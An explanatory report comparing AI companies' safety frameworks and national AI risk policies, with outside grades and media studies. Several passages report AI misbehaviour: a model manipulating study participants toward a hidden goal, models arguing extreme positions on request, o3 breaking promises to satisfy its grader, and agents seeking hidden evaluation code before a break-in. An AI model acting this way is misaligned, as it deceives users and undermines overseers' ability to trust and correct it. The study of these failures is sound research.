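None of the twelve frameworks includes emotional dependence on chatbots, failures among interacting AI agents, or gradual disempowerment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind left out emotional dependence when they revised their lists in 2025, although Character.AI was already facing lawsuits over teenagers' self-harm. Most frameworks cover only catastrophes, so they exclude harm that affects people one at a time. Leaving such harm to a company's other policies is reasonable if those policies have comparable force.

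### OpenAI drops persuasion and Google DeepMind adds manipulation

OpenAI's original framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* lists these areas and was published in April 2025, on the day the second version came out. In that version, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its research list and left persuasion off both of its lists.

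OpenAI explained in one paragraph why it was not tracking persuasion. It said persuasion did not meet its criteria for tracking, and referred to its definition of severe harm. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as labels that show where a picture or video came from. It also said that its rules already forbade people to use its products to manipulate political views, and that it would continue to study persuasion and investigate misuse.

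Persuasion probably does not meet that definition, since swinging an election does not in itself kill thousands of people. It may also fail the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because opinions usually change slowly. But a critic could reasonably argue that it meets this requirement, because an election result is very hard to undo.

Several critics Goldman and Kahn quoted thought OpenAI's criteria overlooked what mattered. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, said the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might give a risk lower priority just as their systems were approaching it.

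The anonymous safety researcher who defended the decision thought OpenAI's terms of service could deal with malicious persuasion. He also considered persuasion less clearly harmful than help with a weapon. In support of this, researchers at Cornell and MIT found that talking to a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. But knowledge of biology is useful too, and OpenAI tracks it as a risk while pointing to the cures it may bring.

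Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. Flynn and colleagues wrote that this built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. The new threshold describes a model that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, where severe harm could reasonably result. A company representative told Axios that Google had developed new tests for this risk (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

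Google DeepMind and OpenAI reason more alike than their decisions suggest. Google DeepMind calls its manipulation threshold exploratory. It also argues against costly extra security for models that reach it, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI gave much the same reasons when it removed persuasion. In April 2026 Google DeepMind introduced lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm, though only for CBRN weapons and for models that might escape oversight. In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research group GovAI welcomed the lower thresholds but found the line between significant and severe harm unclear.

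### What a test for manipulation involves

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments that Google DeepMind researchers ran with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Each participant rated an opinion about public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while a control group read one-sided information on cards. Afterwards, everyone rated the opinion again and could act on it, including by committing money.

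In every conversation, the model had a hidden goal of winning the participant over to one side. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics and another not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

Suppose average support for an investment rises from 40 to 55 after the conversations and from 40 to 48 after the cards. The effect of talking to the model is 15 − 8 = 7 points. The measure counts any change of mind, so some of those 7 points may come from good arguments. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call the measure persuasive efficacy, and separately count how often the model uses manipulative tactics.

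The researchers found that the model could manipulate people when told to, and that it changed what they believed and did. The results varied by topic and country, and *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) adds that the model was least effective on health. Using more manipulative tactics did not reliably change more minds.

Because the number of tactics doesn't predict success, a company can't rely on software that counts them in transcripts. It has to recruit people, which makes testing expensive, and results from one country or topic may not apply to another. The researchers also can't ethically cause serious harm in an experiment, so they can only infer whether a model has reached a threshold that depends on severe harm.

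### Four explanations for the difference

The difficulty of testing partly explains OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the tracked categories as areas with mature tests, and OpenAI wants automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases. An experiment with thousands of volunteers doesn't fit that plan well. But OpenAI had assessed persuasion under the earlier framework, so some testing was possible, and Google DeepMind added manipulation despite the same difficulty.

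Culture may explain why the same difficulty led to different decisions. OpenAI wants a good test before it fully tracks a danger, while Google DeepMind put manipulation on its list, marked it as exploratory and kept developing tests for it. The companies differ in how much evidence they require before listing a danger, much as the epistemic cultures Knorr Cetina described in physics and biology differ. Expertise probably mattered too. Google DeepMind's researchers had published a classification of AI manipulation in 2024, so the company already had people who could turn the worry into a test.

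However, OpenAI had put persuasion on its first list and had staff who studied it, so its culture did not hide the danger. *Obsolete* reports that several senior safety staff, including John Schulman and Lilian Weng, left in the year before the change, but there is no evidence that they would have kept persuasion on the list.

Google had at least as much financial reason as OpenAI to avoid the subject, because it also has a popular chatbot and earns most of its money from advertising, a business built on influencing people. The revenue motive that Oren Etzioni suspected at OpenAI therefore does not explain the difference between the companies well. Revenue may still have affected OpenAI's decision, and an exploratory threshold may have little effect on Google's business if no model comes near it.

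The timing fits legal exposure best. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks just after the European Union's draft code of practice made some tests for disinformation voluntary, as Goldman and Kahn noted. The final code, which covers harmful manipulation, came out in July 2025, two months before Google DeepMind added that risk. In May 2026 OpenAI listed manipulation as a risk again, in its separate document for regulators.

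Legal pressure led OpenAI to add manipulation to its list, but not to set a measurable threshold for it. In the legal document, OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for cyberattack, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release usually works better than testing beforehand. The document also counts a single incident as severe harm if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower bar than the one in OpenAI's own framework.

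The GovAI reviewer points out that Google DeepMind has not written a separate document for regulators. The companies therefore appear to disagree partly because they cover manipulation in different documents. The rest of the apparent disagreement seems to come mainly from their different standards of evidence.

A company's list is also a poor guide to how its models behave. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would argue for harmful positions on topics such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models refused nearly every time, even though OpenAI was not tracking persuasion. Google DeepMind was tracking manipulation, but its Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. The test measured the models' willingness to persuade, not their success in changing minds.

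### How outside reviewers grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, regularly has experts grade AI companies on safety. For the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers assessed nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. Four of the areas bear most directly on which dangers a company tests for:

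| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F |
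| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F |

The grades differ far more than the lists of dangers in the companies' frameworks. xAI's framework lists loss of control and sets numerical thresholds, but the reviewers found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. OpenAI's framework leaves part of that danger to further research, but the company has shown with Astra that crossing a threshold can slow its work.

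The ranking also depends on which dangers count. Meta is fourth overall, but on current harms it scores below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, neither of which has published a framework.

The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a dangerous level. In December 2025, METR counted all four among the eight companies whose policies set conditions for halting development. Anthropic made the change in version 3.0 of its policy, where it also committed to publish reports on its models' risks and, in some cases, have outsiders review them.

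A company can argue that stopping alone would only let a less careful competitor take the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they support the option of a pause, but only if their competitors stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. The weakness of this position is that a company can keep every promise while nobody pauses. Still, Constantin reports that in August 2026, after the reviewers had finished, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold without waiting for other companies.

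The index reflects the institute's priorities. The institute made existential safety one of the six areas, although it acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address the subject. One indicator is whether a company supported a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. No indicator is specifically about discrimination, although some of the benchmarks the index uses include questions on it. The index does cover some present harms, such as military use and companies' responses to deaths linked to chatbots.

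These priorities affect the level of the grades more than the order of the top companies. On a scale where an A is 4 and every area counts equally, leaving out existential safety raises Anthropic's average from 2.55 to 2.80. The top four companies stay in the same order, but someone who cares only about present harms would rank the companies below them quite differently.

### How much the companies copy one another

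The frameworks agree partly because the companies read one another's work. OpenAI says that Meta's framework influenced its five criteria, and that its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Several companies also imagine much the same person trying to make a weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI describe someone with a basic technical background, Microsoft someone with a science or engineering education, and G42 someone with only introductory biology.

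Google DeepMind described its manipulation threshold as "subject to further research" and said it "may be substantially changed over time". A month later, OpenAI used the same two phrases about manipulation in its legal document.

Copying can spread good practice, and a small company may sensibly adopt a threat model that a larger one developed with biologists. But because of copying, the eleven companies that list biological or chemical weapons did not make eleven independent judgements. If the first companies overlooked a danger, later ones could easily overlook it too.

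The companies can also weaken their rules in response to one another. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards, although it promises to announce the change and remain stricter than the competitor. Google DeepMind considers whether other public models already have the same dangerous ability, because its own model may add little risk if they do. Each argument makes sense for a single release, but if every company uses it, the least careful one has a large influence on everyone's standards.

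Microsoft took a somewhat different approach in September 2026 with a draft code of conduct for its own models. THE Journal, in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The code requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task if it can finish only by getting around the rules.

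Microsoft's framework, like most of the others, concerns what a model can do, whereas its draft code concerns how a model behaves, so even a weak model would break the code by resisting shutdown. OpenAI also has rules for its models' behaviour, so the draft is less unusual than a comparison of frameworks alone would suggest. Microsoft had not yet used the code in training when it published the draft, and it plans to start applying a revised version in 2027.

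## 2023 to 2026: how countries differ in the AI failures they prepare for

Governments can legally require companies to test for one danger and let them decide whether to test for another. The European Union, the United States and China all promise safe AI, but their laws and official guidance prioritize different failures. Most other countries have to prepare for AI systems that others built.

### Counting words in policy texts

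*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares the vocabulary of American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. The texts include the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

Guo and Zhang first joined set phrases such as "high risk" into single terms. A program then moved through the texts, looking at 15 words at a time, and recorded which terms appeared together. Common words often meet by chance, so the program scored each pair by how far it exceeded chance:

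NPMI(*x*, *y*) = ln[*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*) × *P*(*y*))] / −ln *P*(*x*, *y*)

Here *P*(*x*) is the share of 15-word windows that contain term *x*, and *P*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both terms. The score (normalised pointwise mutual information) is 0 for unrelated terms and 1 for terms that always appear together. Suppose a text has 10,000 windows, of which 200 contain "safety", 100 contain "health" and 50 contain both. If the terms were unrelated, about 2 windows would contain both. The actual number is 25 times that, so the score is ln 25 / −ln 0.005, or 0.61.

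Guo and Zhang removed most of the weak links and drew a network for each jurisdiction. Their published figures fit networks of 50 terms, in which a term can have at most 49 links:

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms with the most links | high risk (18), AI system (16), right (15), fundamental rights (15) | risk (19), AI (18), right (18), privacy (17) | *anquan*, meaning safety or security (14), AI (12), model (11) |
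| Terms best connected to other well-connected terms | conformity assessment, notified body, quality management | education, employment, finance | generated content, labelling, content |
| Closest companions of "safety" or *anquan* | health, security | robustness, reliability | stability, evaluation |

In Guo and Zhang's interpretation, the EU treats AI as a product that must be certified before sale, which is why the network centres on inspections and the "notified bodies" that carry them out. The United States treats it as a system that engineers should make reliable, with separate rules for schools, employers and banks. China treats it as a source of content that the state must keep from disturbing society. They conclude that the three are governing different things under the same name, so agreeing on "AI safety" at a summit resolves little of what divides them.

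The evidence only weakly supports that conclusion. "Right" has more links in the American texts than in the European ones, which counts against the theory that Europeans think about rights and Americans about engineering. The American link between safety and robustness also seems to rest on a single sentence. A word that occurs once falls into 15 windows as the program passes over it, and "robustness" appears in exactly 15, of which 14 also contain "safety". The formula can give such chance pairings high scores. In the invented text above, a word that occurred once, right beside "safety", would score 0.58, almost as much as "health".

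The results also depend on which documents the study used. The AI Act is a law about products, so product inspection is bound to be central to it. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, so part of the study's account of the United States was out of date before it appeared. The networks are a fair summary of what each government had been writing rules about, but much weaker evidence of how its officials think.

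### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* covers protection from both accidents and enemies. It appears twice on the cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), China's main official guidance on AI risk. The official English version translates it as "safety" in the title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the name of the committee that wrote the document, National Technical Committee 260. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the translation newsletter ChinAI, uses "Safety/Security".

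A Chinese company that announces an *anquan* test may therefore have checked whether its model explains how to make a weapon, leaks personal data or criticises the Communist Party. Foreign readers will overestimate how much safety research Chinese companies do if they count every such test as safety research, and will miss the tests for weapon-making instructions if they dismiss them all as censorship.

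The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is wary of how Chinese officials use the word "safety." It argues that the Party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that some of what the state calls safe would be unsafe by the standards of freer societies. But the official usage has been changing. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told the China Media Project that officials used to mean mostly ideological security, political stability and control of content. Around the time of a major Party meeting in 2024, they began to use the term in ways closer to Western usage, with some connection to catastrophe, though it may also keep its older meaning.

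In July 2026 President Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first known mention of that danger in AI specifically. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford series on Chinese technology policy, were not sure he meant the same thing by the phrase as AI safety researchers do.

### What Chinese officials list

TC260's framework sorts risks into three kinds. Inherent risks come from models, data and systems, application risks come from how people use them, and secondary risks are wider effects on society. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives lost jobs, energy use, over-reliance and AI beyond human control as examples of secondary risks in the 2025 version. Few Western lists put unemployment and loss of human control under the same heading.

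That version also graded risks on five levels, from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The grade depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. The 2026 version calls innovation the first priority. It also adds an appendix on agents, and its preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control.

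The framework is guidance, and China's enforceable rules, which Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, are narrower. Since 2023, a company whose public chatbot could influence opinion has had to register it and pass a security assessment before release. Among other things, the company must show that the model upholds "core socialist values". A national standard from April 2025 lists 31 risks to check, covering content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. A draft from February 2024 had also included instructions to watch for models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to return to those dangers, and acknowledge that current rules mainly address content and ordinary security.

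They think China already has a place to put them. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 names AI alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as something to monitor. Chinese law divides every emergency into four phases:

- prevention and preparedness
- monitoring and early warning
- response and rescue
- recovery and reconstruction

Zhang and colleagues argue that frontier safety frameworks, the kind Western companies publish, would fill the gaps in preparation and early warning. Developers prepare by setting a capability threshold and planning safeguards for it, and they get early warning by repeatedly testing models for that capability. Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators refuse to register a model unless its developer has such a framework and has tested for catastrophic risks.

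Seismologists have long records of earthquakes, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes, so the comparison works less well in practice than in theory. Zhang and colleagues also concede that a threshold helps only with a danger that somebody has foreseen and can measure. The Chinese state's own plans have not gone far in this direction. Its September 2025 guidelines for AI emergencies barely mention frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

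Chinese regulators moved ahead of the big companies' frameworks on at least one danger, emotional dependence on chatbots, which none of those frameworks covers. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports a ban on virtual partners for children. The Chinese government already supervised what young people saw online, so it could treat emotional dependence as another kind of harmful content without first deciding whether it counted as a catastrophe.

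### What Chinese developers study

Official priorities are a poor guide to what Chinese researchers work on. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that promotes AI safety, counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in the half-year before May 2024. According to its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), the papers covered topics that developers did not have to address to register a chatbot, including misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness" in language models.

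In July 2025 Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework that works much like those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A model that nears a "yellow line" needs extra safeguards, and one that crosses a "red line" may not be released or developed further. The framework covers dangers including cyberattack, biological threats and loss of control. For biology, it recommends two sets of test questions that American researchers wrote. Zhang and colleagues cite an assessment by the AI Frontiers project, which found that the Shanghai laboratory's tests were converging with American and British ones.

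Shared tests explain some of that convergence. Anyone can download a public benchmark, and a laboratory that uses one tests for the failures its makers expected. The Shanghai researchers may well have arrived at the same worry independently, but their choice of test isn't evidence that they did.

Chinese companies have published less than the laboratory. Three of them promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to write safety frameworks. None had done so when Zhang and colleagues wrote, but neither had five of the other 17 signatories. In a Concordia AI survey, only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk test results. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking but did not publish the results.

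Interest appears to have grown more recently. In the autumn of 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking by agents, a new safety department at ByteDance, and limits on hacking in the Kimi models. In its monitoring for the first quarter of 2026, however, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Companies have an obvious reason to prefer work on misuse, since a scam made with their chatbot can involve them with the police.

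State researchers have ranked loss of control and misuse in a similar order. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a government-affiliated think tank accepts that very advanced AI might escape control, but gives this a medium-to-low priority because it considers this unlikely soon. The same institute tested coding models and found that most had too little protection against misuse for cyberattacks. Its officials seem to be following the evidence available to them. An effective altruist could agree that loss of control is unlikely soon and still rank it first, because so many people might die.

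### Dangers named in law

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, names weapons, cyberattack and models that evade their developer's control, but not manipulation.

The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable models, and a company can follow the Code to show that it meets them. A company that refuses must show compliance another way. Companies that follow the Code write a framework with tiers of risk, including at least one that no existing model has reached, so that they plan for a danger before it arrives. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it, with fines of up to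 $1 million for violations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly the same text but allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat offenders.

Once a danger is on such a list, a company has to assess it, though it can decide how. Even a company with doubts complies, as OpenAI did over manipulation. Somebody has to write the threat model, run or buy the tests and sign the document. This gives consultants and non-profits a reason to develop better tests, and students a reason to learn how to build them. A danger that isn't on the list gets none of this help, however serious it is.

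A few companies and METR chose most of the threat models on these lists in 2023. Legislators adopted them, and the law now requires other companies to use them. Zhang and colleagues note that company frameworks informed the rules in Europe, California and New York. The lists did not come from an independent study of what might go wrong. Zhang and colleagues see an "emerging global consensus" in the overlap with TC260's list, but it could equally be one early judgement that spread.

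The AI Act also writes the split between AI safety and AI ethics into law. Its rules for general-purpose models cover large-scale dangers from a model's capabilities, while separate rules for "high-risk" systems cover uses such as hiring, where discrimination is the main worry. A company may need different staff for each set of rules, and no particular person has to check whether one failure could belong to both. By contrast, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* points out that the main American federal guidance lists the qualities of a trustworthy system without prescribing which risks to consider.

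### Two safety institutes change their names

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the United States soon set up its own. Both tested advanced models, usually with the companies' cooperation. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

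In March 2025 WIRED reported that new instructions to the US AI Safety Institute's research partners dropped "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, and began assessing foreign AI, including checking it for back doors. Its first major assessment, published in September, rated DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones.

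The British institute's research changed little when it was renamed. It still studied how models might escape control, and in July 2025 its researchers and several universities published a study of political persuasion by chatbots, with nearly 77,000 participants. The change was greater in the United States, because tests for unfair treatment of minorities and tests for "ideological bias" detect different failures.

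Politics is a better explanation than new evidence for why the American and British governments shifted their attention away from discrimination by AI, since neither claimed that it had become rarer. The American change followed an election, and the British change came from a government that had been in office for seven months and was courting AI investment.

China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which has both aims in its name. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China had increasingly used AI for economic growth since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Three very different governments thus stressed growth in the same few months, possibly because each feared falling behind the others. However, Shazeda Ahmed, who asks people in China whether they feel they are in an arms race with the United States, said in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda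 Ahmed* that they often say no and talk about domestic problems instead, such as graduates who can't find work.

### African strategies put development first

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten African governments and the African Union. They also read the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union, and rated each document by hand. All 14 strategies got the top rating for their emphasis on development. Nigeria, for example, connects AI with its ambition to become a trillion-dollar economy. On safety the ratings varied:

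| Emphasis on safety | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Nigeria, Morocco |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

Politicians' speeches sometimes differ from the strategies. Ethiopia's strategy rates medium to high on safety, but its leaders' statements rate low.

Where governments do discuss AI risk, they mostly focus on disinformation, privacy, biased software, cybercrime and lost jobs. These are sensible worries. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and automated accounts inflamed ethnic tensions, and OpenAI has reported attempts to use its models to influence a presidential election in Ghana. Iluobe and Selvan found little discussion of what they call structural risks, such as concentrated power, dependence on foreign technology and very capable AI with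 the wrong goals.

They argue that a shortage of clinics and electricity only partly explains why some countries would treat safety as a luxury, since some of the harms have already arrived. They also cite research on how large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as urgent.

In Iluobe and Selvan's table, half of the strategies rate medium to high or better on safety, which is a better result than their argument suggests. Kenya's strategy also discusses "data colonialism" and the power of platforms, which seem to fit their definition of structural risks. Their criteria also have a cultural origin, since they thank participants at an effective altruism conference for inspiration and their title plays on that movement's term for ranking causes. A reviewer from a development bank might have used different criteria and rated the same strategies lower for saying too little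 about power cuts.

People who write AI safety tests seldom have African conditions in mind. The continent produces less than 0.5 per cent of the world's machine-learning and large language models, and only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Iluobe and Selvan cite research showing that safety tests developed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to Africa, partly because of its many languages and the state of local infrastructure. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but comply with it in a language that its developer never tested.

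### What newspapers warn about in six countries

The public hears about AI failures mostly through the news. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 articles in English from January 2022 to October 2024. A language model picked out 12,385 that described harm from AI and sorted the harms into the MIT Risk Repository's seven categories. The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that mention four of them. An article can count under more than one:

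| Kind of risk | US | UK | Australia | India | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 37.3 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 28.9 | 25.1 | 44.6 |
| Malicious use | 31.1 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 25.9 | 24.2 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 18.9 |

South African outlets write the most about inequality and jobs, and Israeli and South African outlets write the most about discrimination. Allaham and colleagues suggest that apartheid's legacy and the conflicts in the Middle East may be the reason, but say they lack the local expertise to know. Overreliance on AI and loss of human agency received the least coverage overall, at 9.3 per cent, which is another sign that slow harms seldom make news.

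Differences within the United States are about as large as those between countries. Discrimination appears in 36.1 per cent of articles from right-wing American outlets and 24.9 per cent from left-wing ones, a gap of 11 points, compared with at most 10 between any two countries. Malicious use appears in 43.1 per cent of articles from the right-wing outlets, a higher share than in any country.

Right-wing and left-wing outlets also describe different failures. Right-wing outlets complained that AI suppressed conservative opinion or drew the American founders as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition match. A risk register with one line for "discrimination" would hide this disagreement, just as the Chinese term *anquan* (safety or security) covers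 both bioweapons and forbidden opinions without distinguishing them.

Nearly two-thirds of the articles in the sample came from American outlets, and the researchers could use only pages that were free to read. English-language papers in India or Israel may also have different readers and cover different worries than papers in Hindi or Hebrew. The national figures therefore describe only part of each country's press, and the smaller differences between countries may mean nothing.

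### Culture against three other explanations

Market position explains Chinese concern about the abuse of open models quite well. Chinese companies often release their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can download and alter them. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing official concern about the abuse of such models. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company admitted it could not control how people modified the model after release. An American company that keeps its weights private can watch its users and cut them off, so it has less reason to study misuse that a developer can't see or stop.

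A shortage of computing power may explain why Chinese companies leave out some safety tests. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes laboratories that treat safety mainly as compliance with content rules and have too little computing power to test as much as they might. A company short of chips will probably run the tests the regulator requires and drop the rest, even if its staff think the others are important.

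African governments talk more about adopting AI than about controlling its development because they depend on foreign models. But all thirteen countries rely mostly on systems from abroad, so this dependence doesn't explain why their safety ratings range from low to high. Form of government doesn't explain the range either, since Morocco, a monarchy, and Nigeria, an elected republic, both rate high.

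China's form of government clearly affects some of the AI failures it prepares for. For example, no democracy requires chatbots to uphold core socialist values before release. But the list of risks in TC260's framework changed across all three versions while the same party was in power. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, attributes the revisions to changes in the technology. The first version dealt with models and their uses, the second added effects on jobs and ethics, and the third turned to agents because AI had begun to carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

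Events also influenced which failures China prepared for. Early in 2026, Chinese companies and local governments rushed to use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act on a person's computer. China's national cybersecurity response team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete important emails or data. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" and that posts about it passed a million views on one social network. Regulators restricted the agent in state-owned companies and government offices, much as regulators almost anywhere might have done.

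The remaining effect of national culture is hard to isolate, and individuals repeatedly depart from the national pattern. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar statements. The collection shows that a senior scientist in China can express this view publicly, but not how common the view is there, because MIRI wants a treaty and was looking for encouraging signs.

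## 2025 and 2026: which failures had been foreseen

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests, OpenAI twice paused some of its work on new models, and eight American states sued OpenAI over harm to chatbot users. People had predicted most of these failures in some form, a few of them decades earlier. Developers had spent years measuring some of the predicted failures but had left others largely to psychiatrists, sociologists and journalists.

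### Reward hacking and pleasing the grader

AI researchers foresaw reward hacking better than any other failure. In 1960, Norbert Wiener imagined a war machine that scored well but destroyed its own country. In 2016, an OpenAI agent playing a boat-racing game circled a lagoon to collect points instead of finishing the race. By 2025, companies were looking for such loopholes in their training tasks and closing them.

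Some researchers had also predicted a more general form of the problem. Companies train models partly by having an automated grader score their work, so a model might learn to figure out what the grader rewards and aim for that, whatever its developers intended. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this possibility at length in 2023. Such a model is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, it behaves exactly like a model that does what they want.

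*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test whether a model follows its developers or its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leaders prefer honesty. In the second, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer finishing the task. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The copy trained on the first set should break the promise less often than the other copy if the model follows its developers, and more often if it follows the grader.

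The researchers tried this on an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each broke its promise, in per cent:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Later | 87 | 9 | 78 |

Both versions tended to follow the grader's preferences, the later one far more strongly. The two had broken the promise about equally often before seeing any documents, so most of the gap comes from how honest the later version became once it "believed" that the grader rewarded honesty. The same trend appeared, on average, in 14 coding tests with trivial preferences, such as which quotation marks to use.

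These versions of o3 were never released as products, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The method may also work less well on newer models. For example, GPT-5.5 treated one choice between the grader and the users as a test and favored the users.

Reward hacking was easy for AI researchers to study because it happens in the training they run every day and shows up in scores. Fixing it also improves the product, since customers don't want code that merely passes its tests. Researchers foresaw the failure, but that did not prevent it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names reward hacking as a main cause of the July break-in and illustrates it with the old boat race example. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model responsible, it found that agents had searched more and more often for hidden files and evaluation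 code, and that the training had reinforced this behavior.

### Agents acting together

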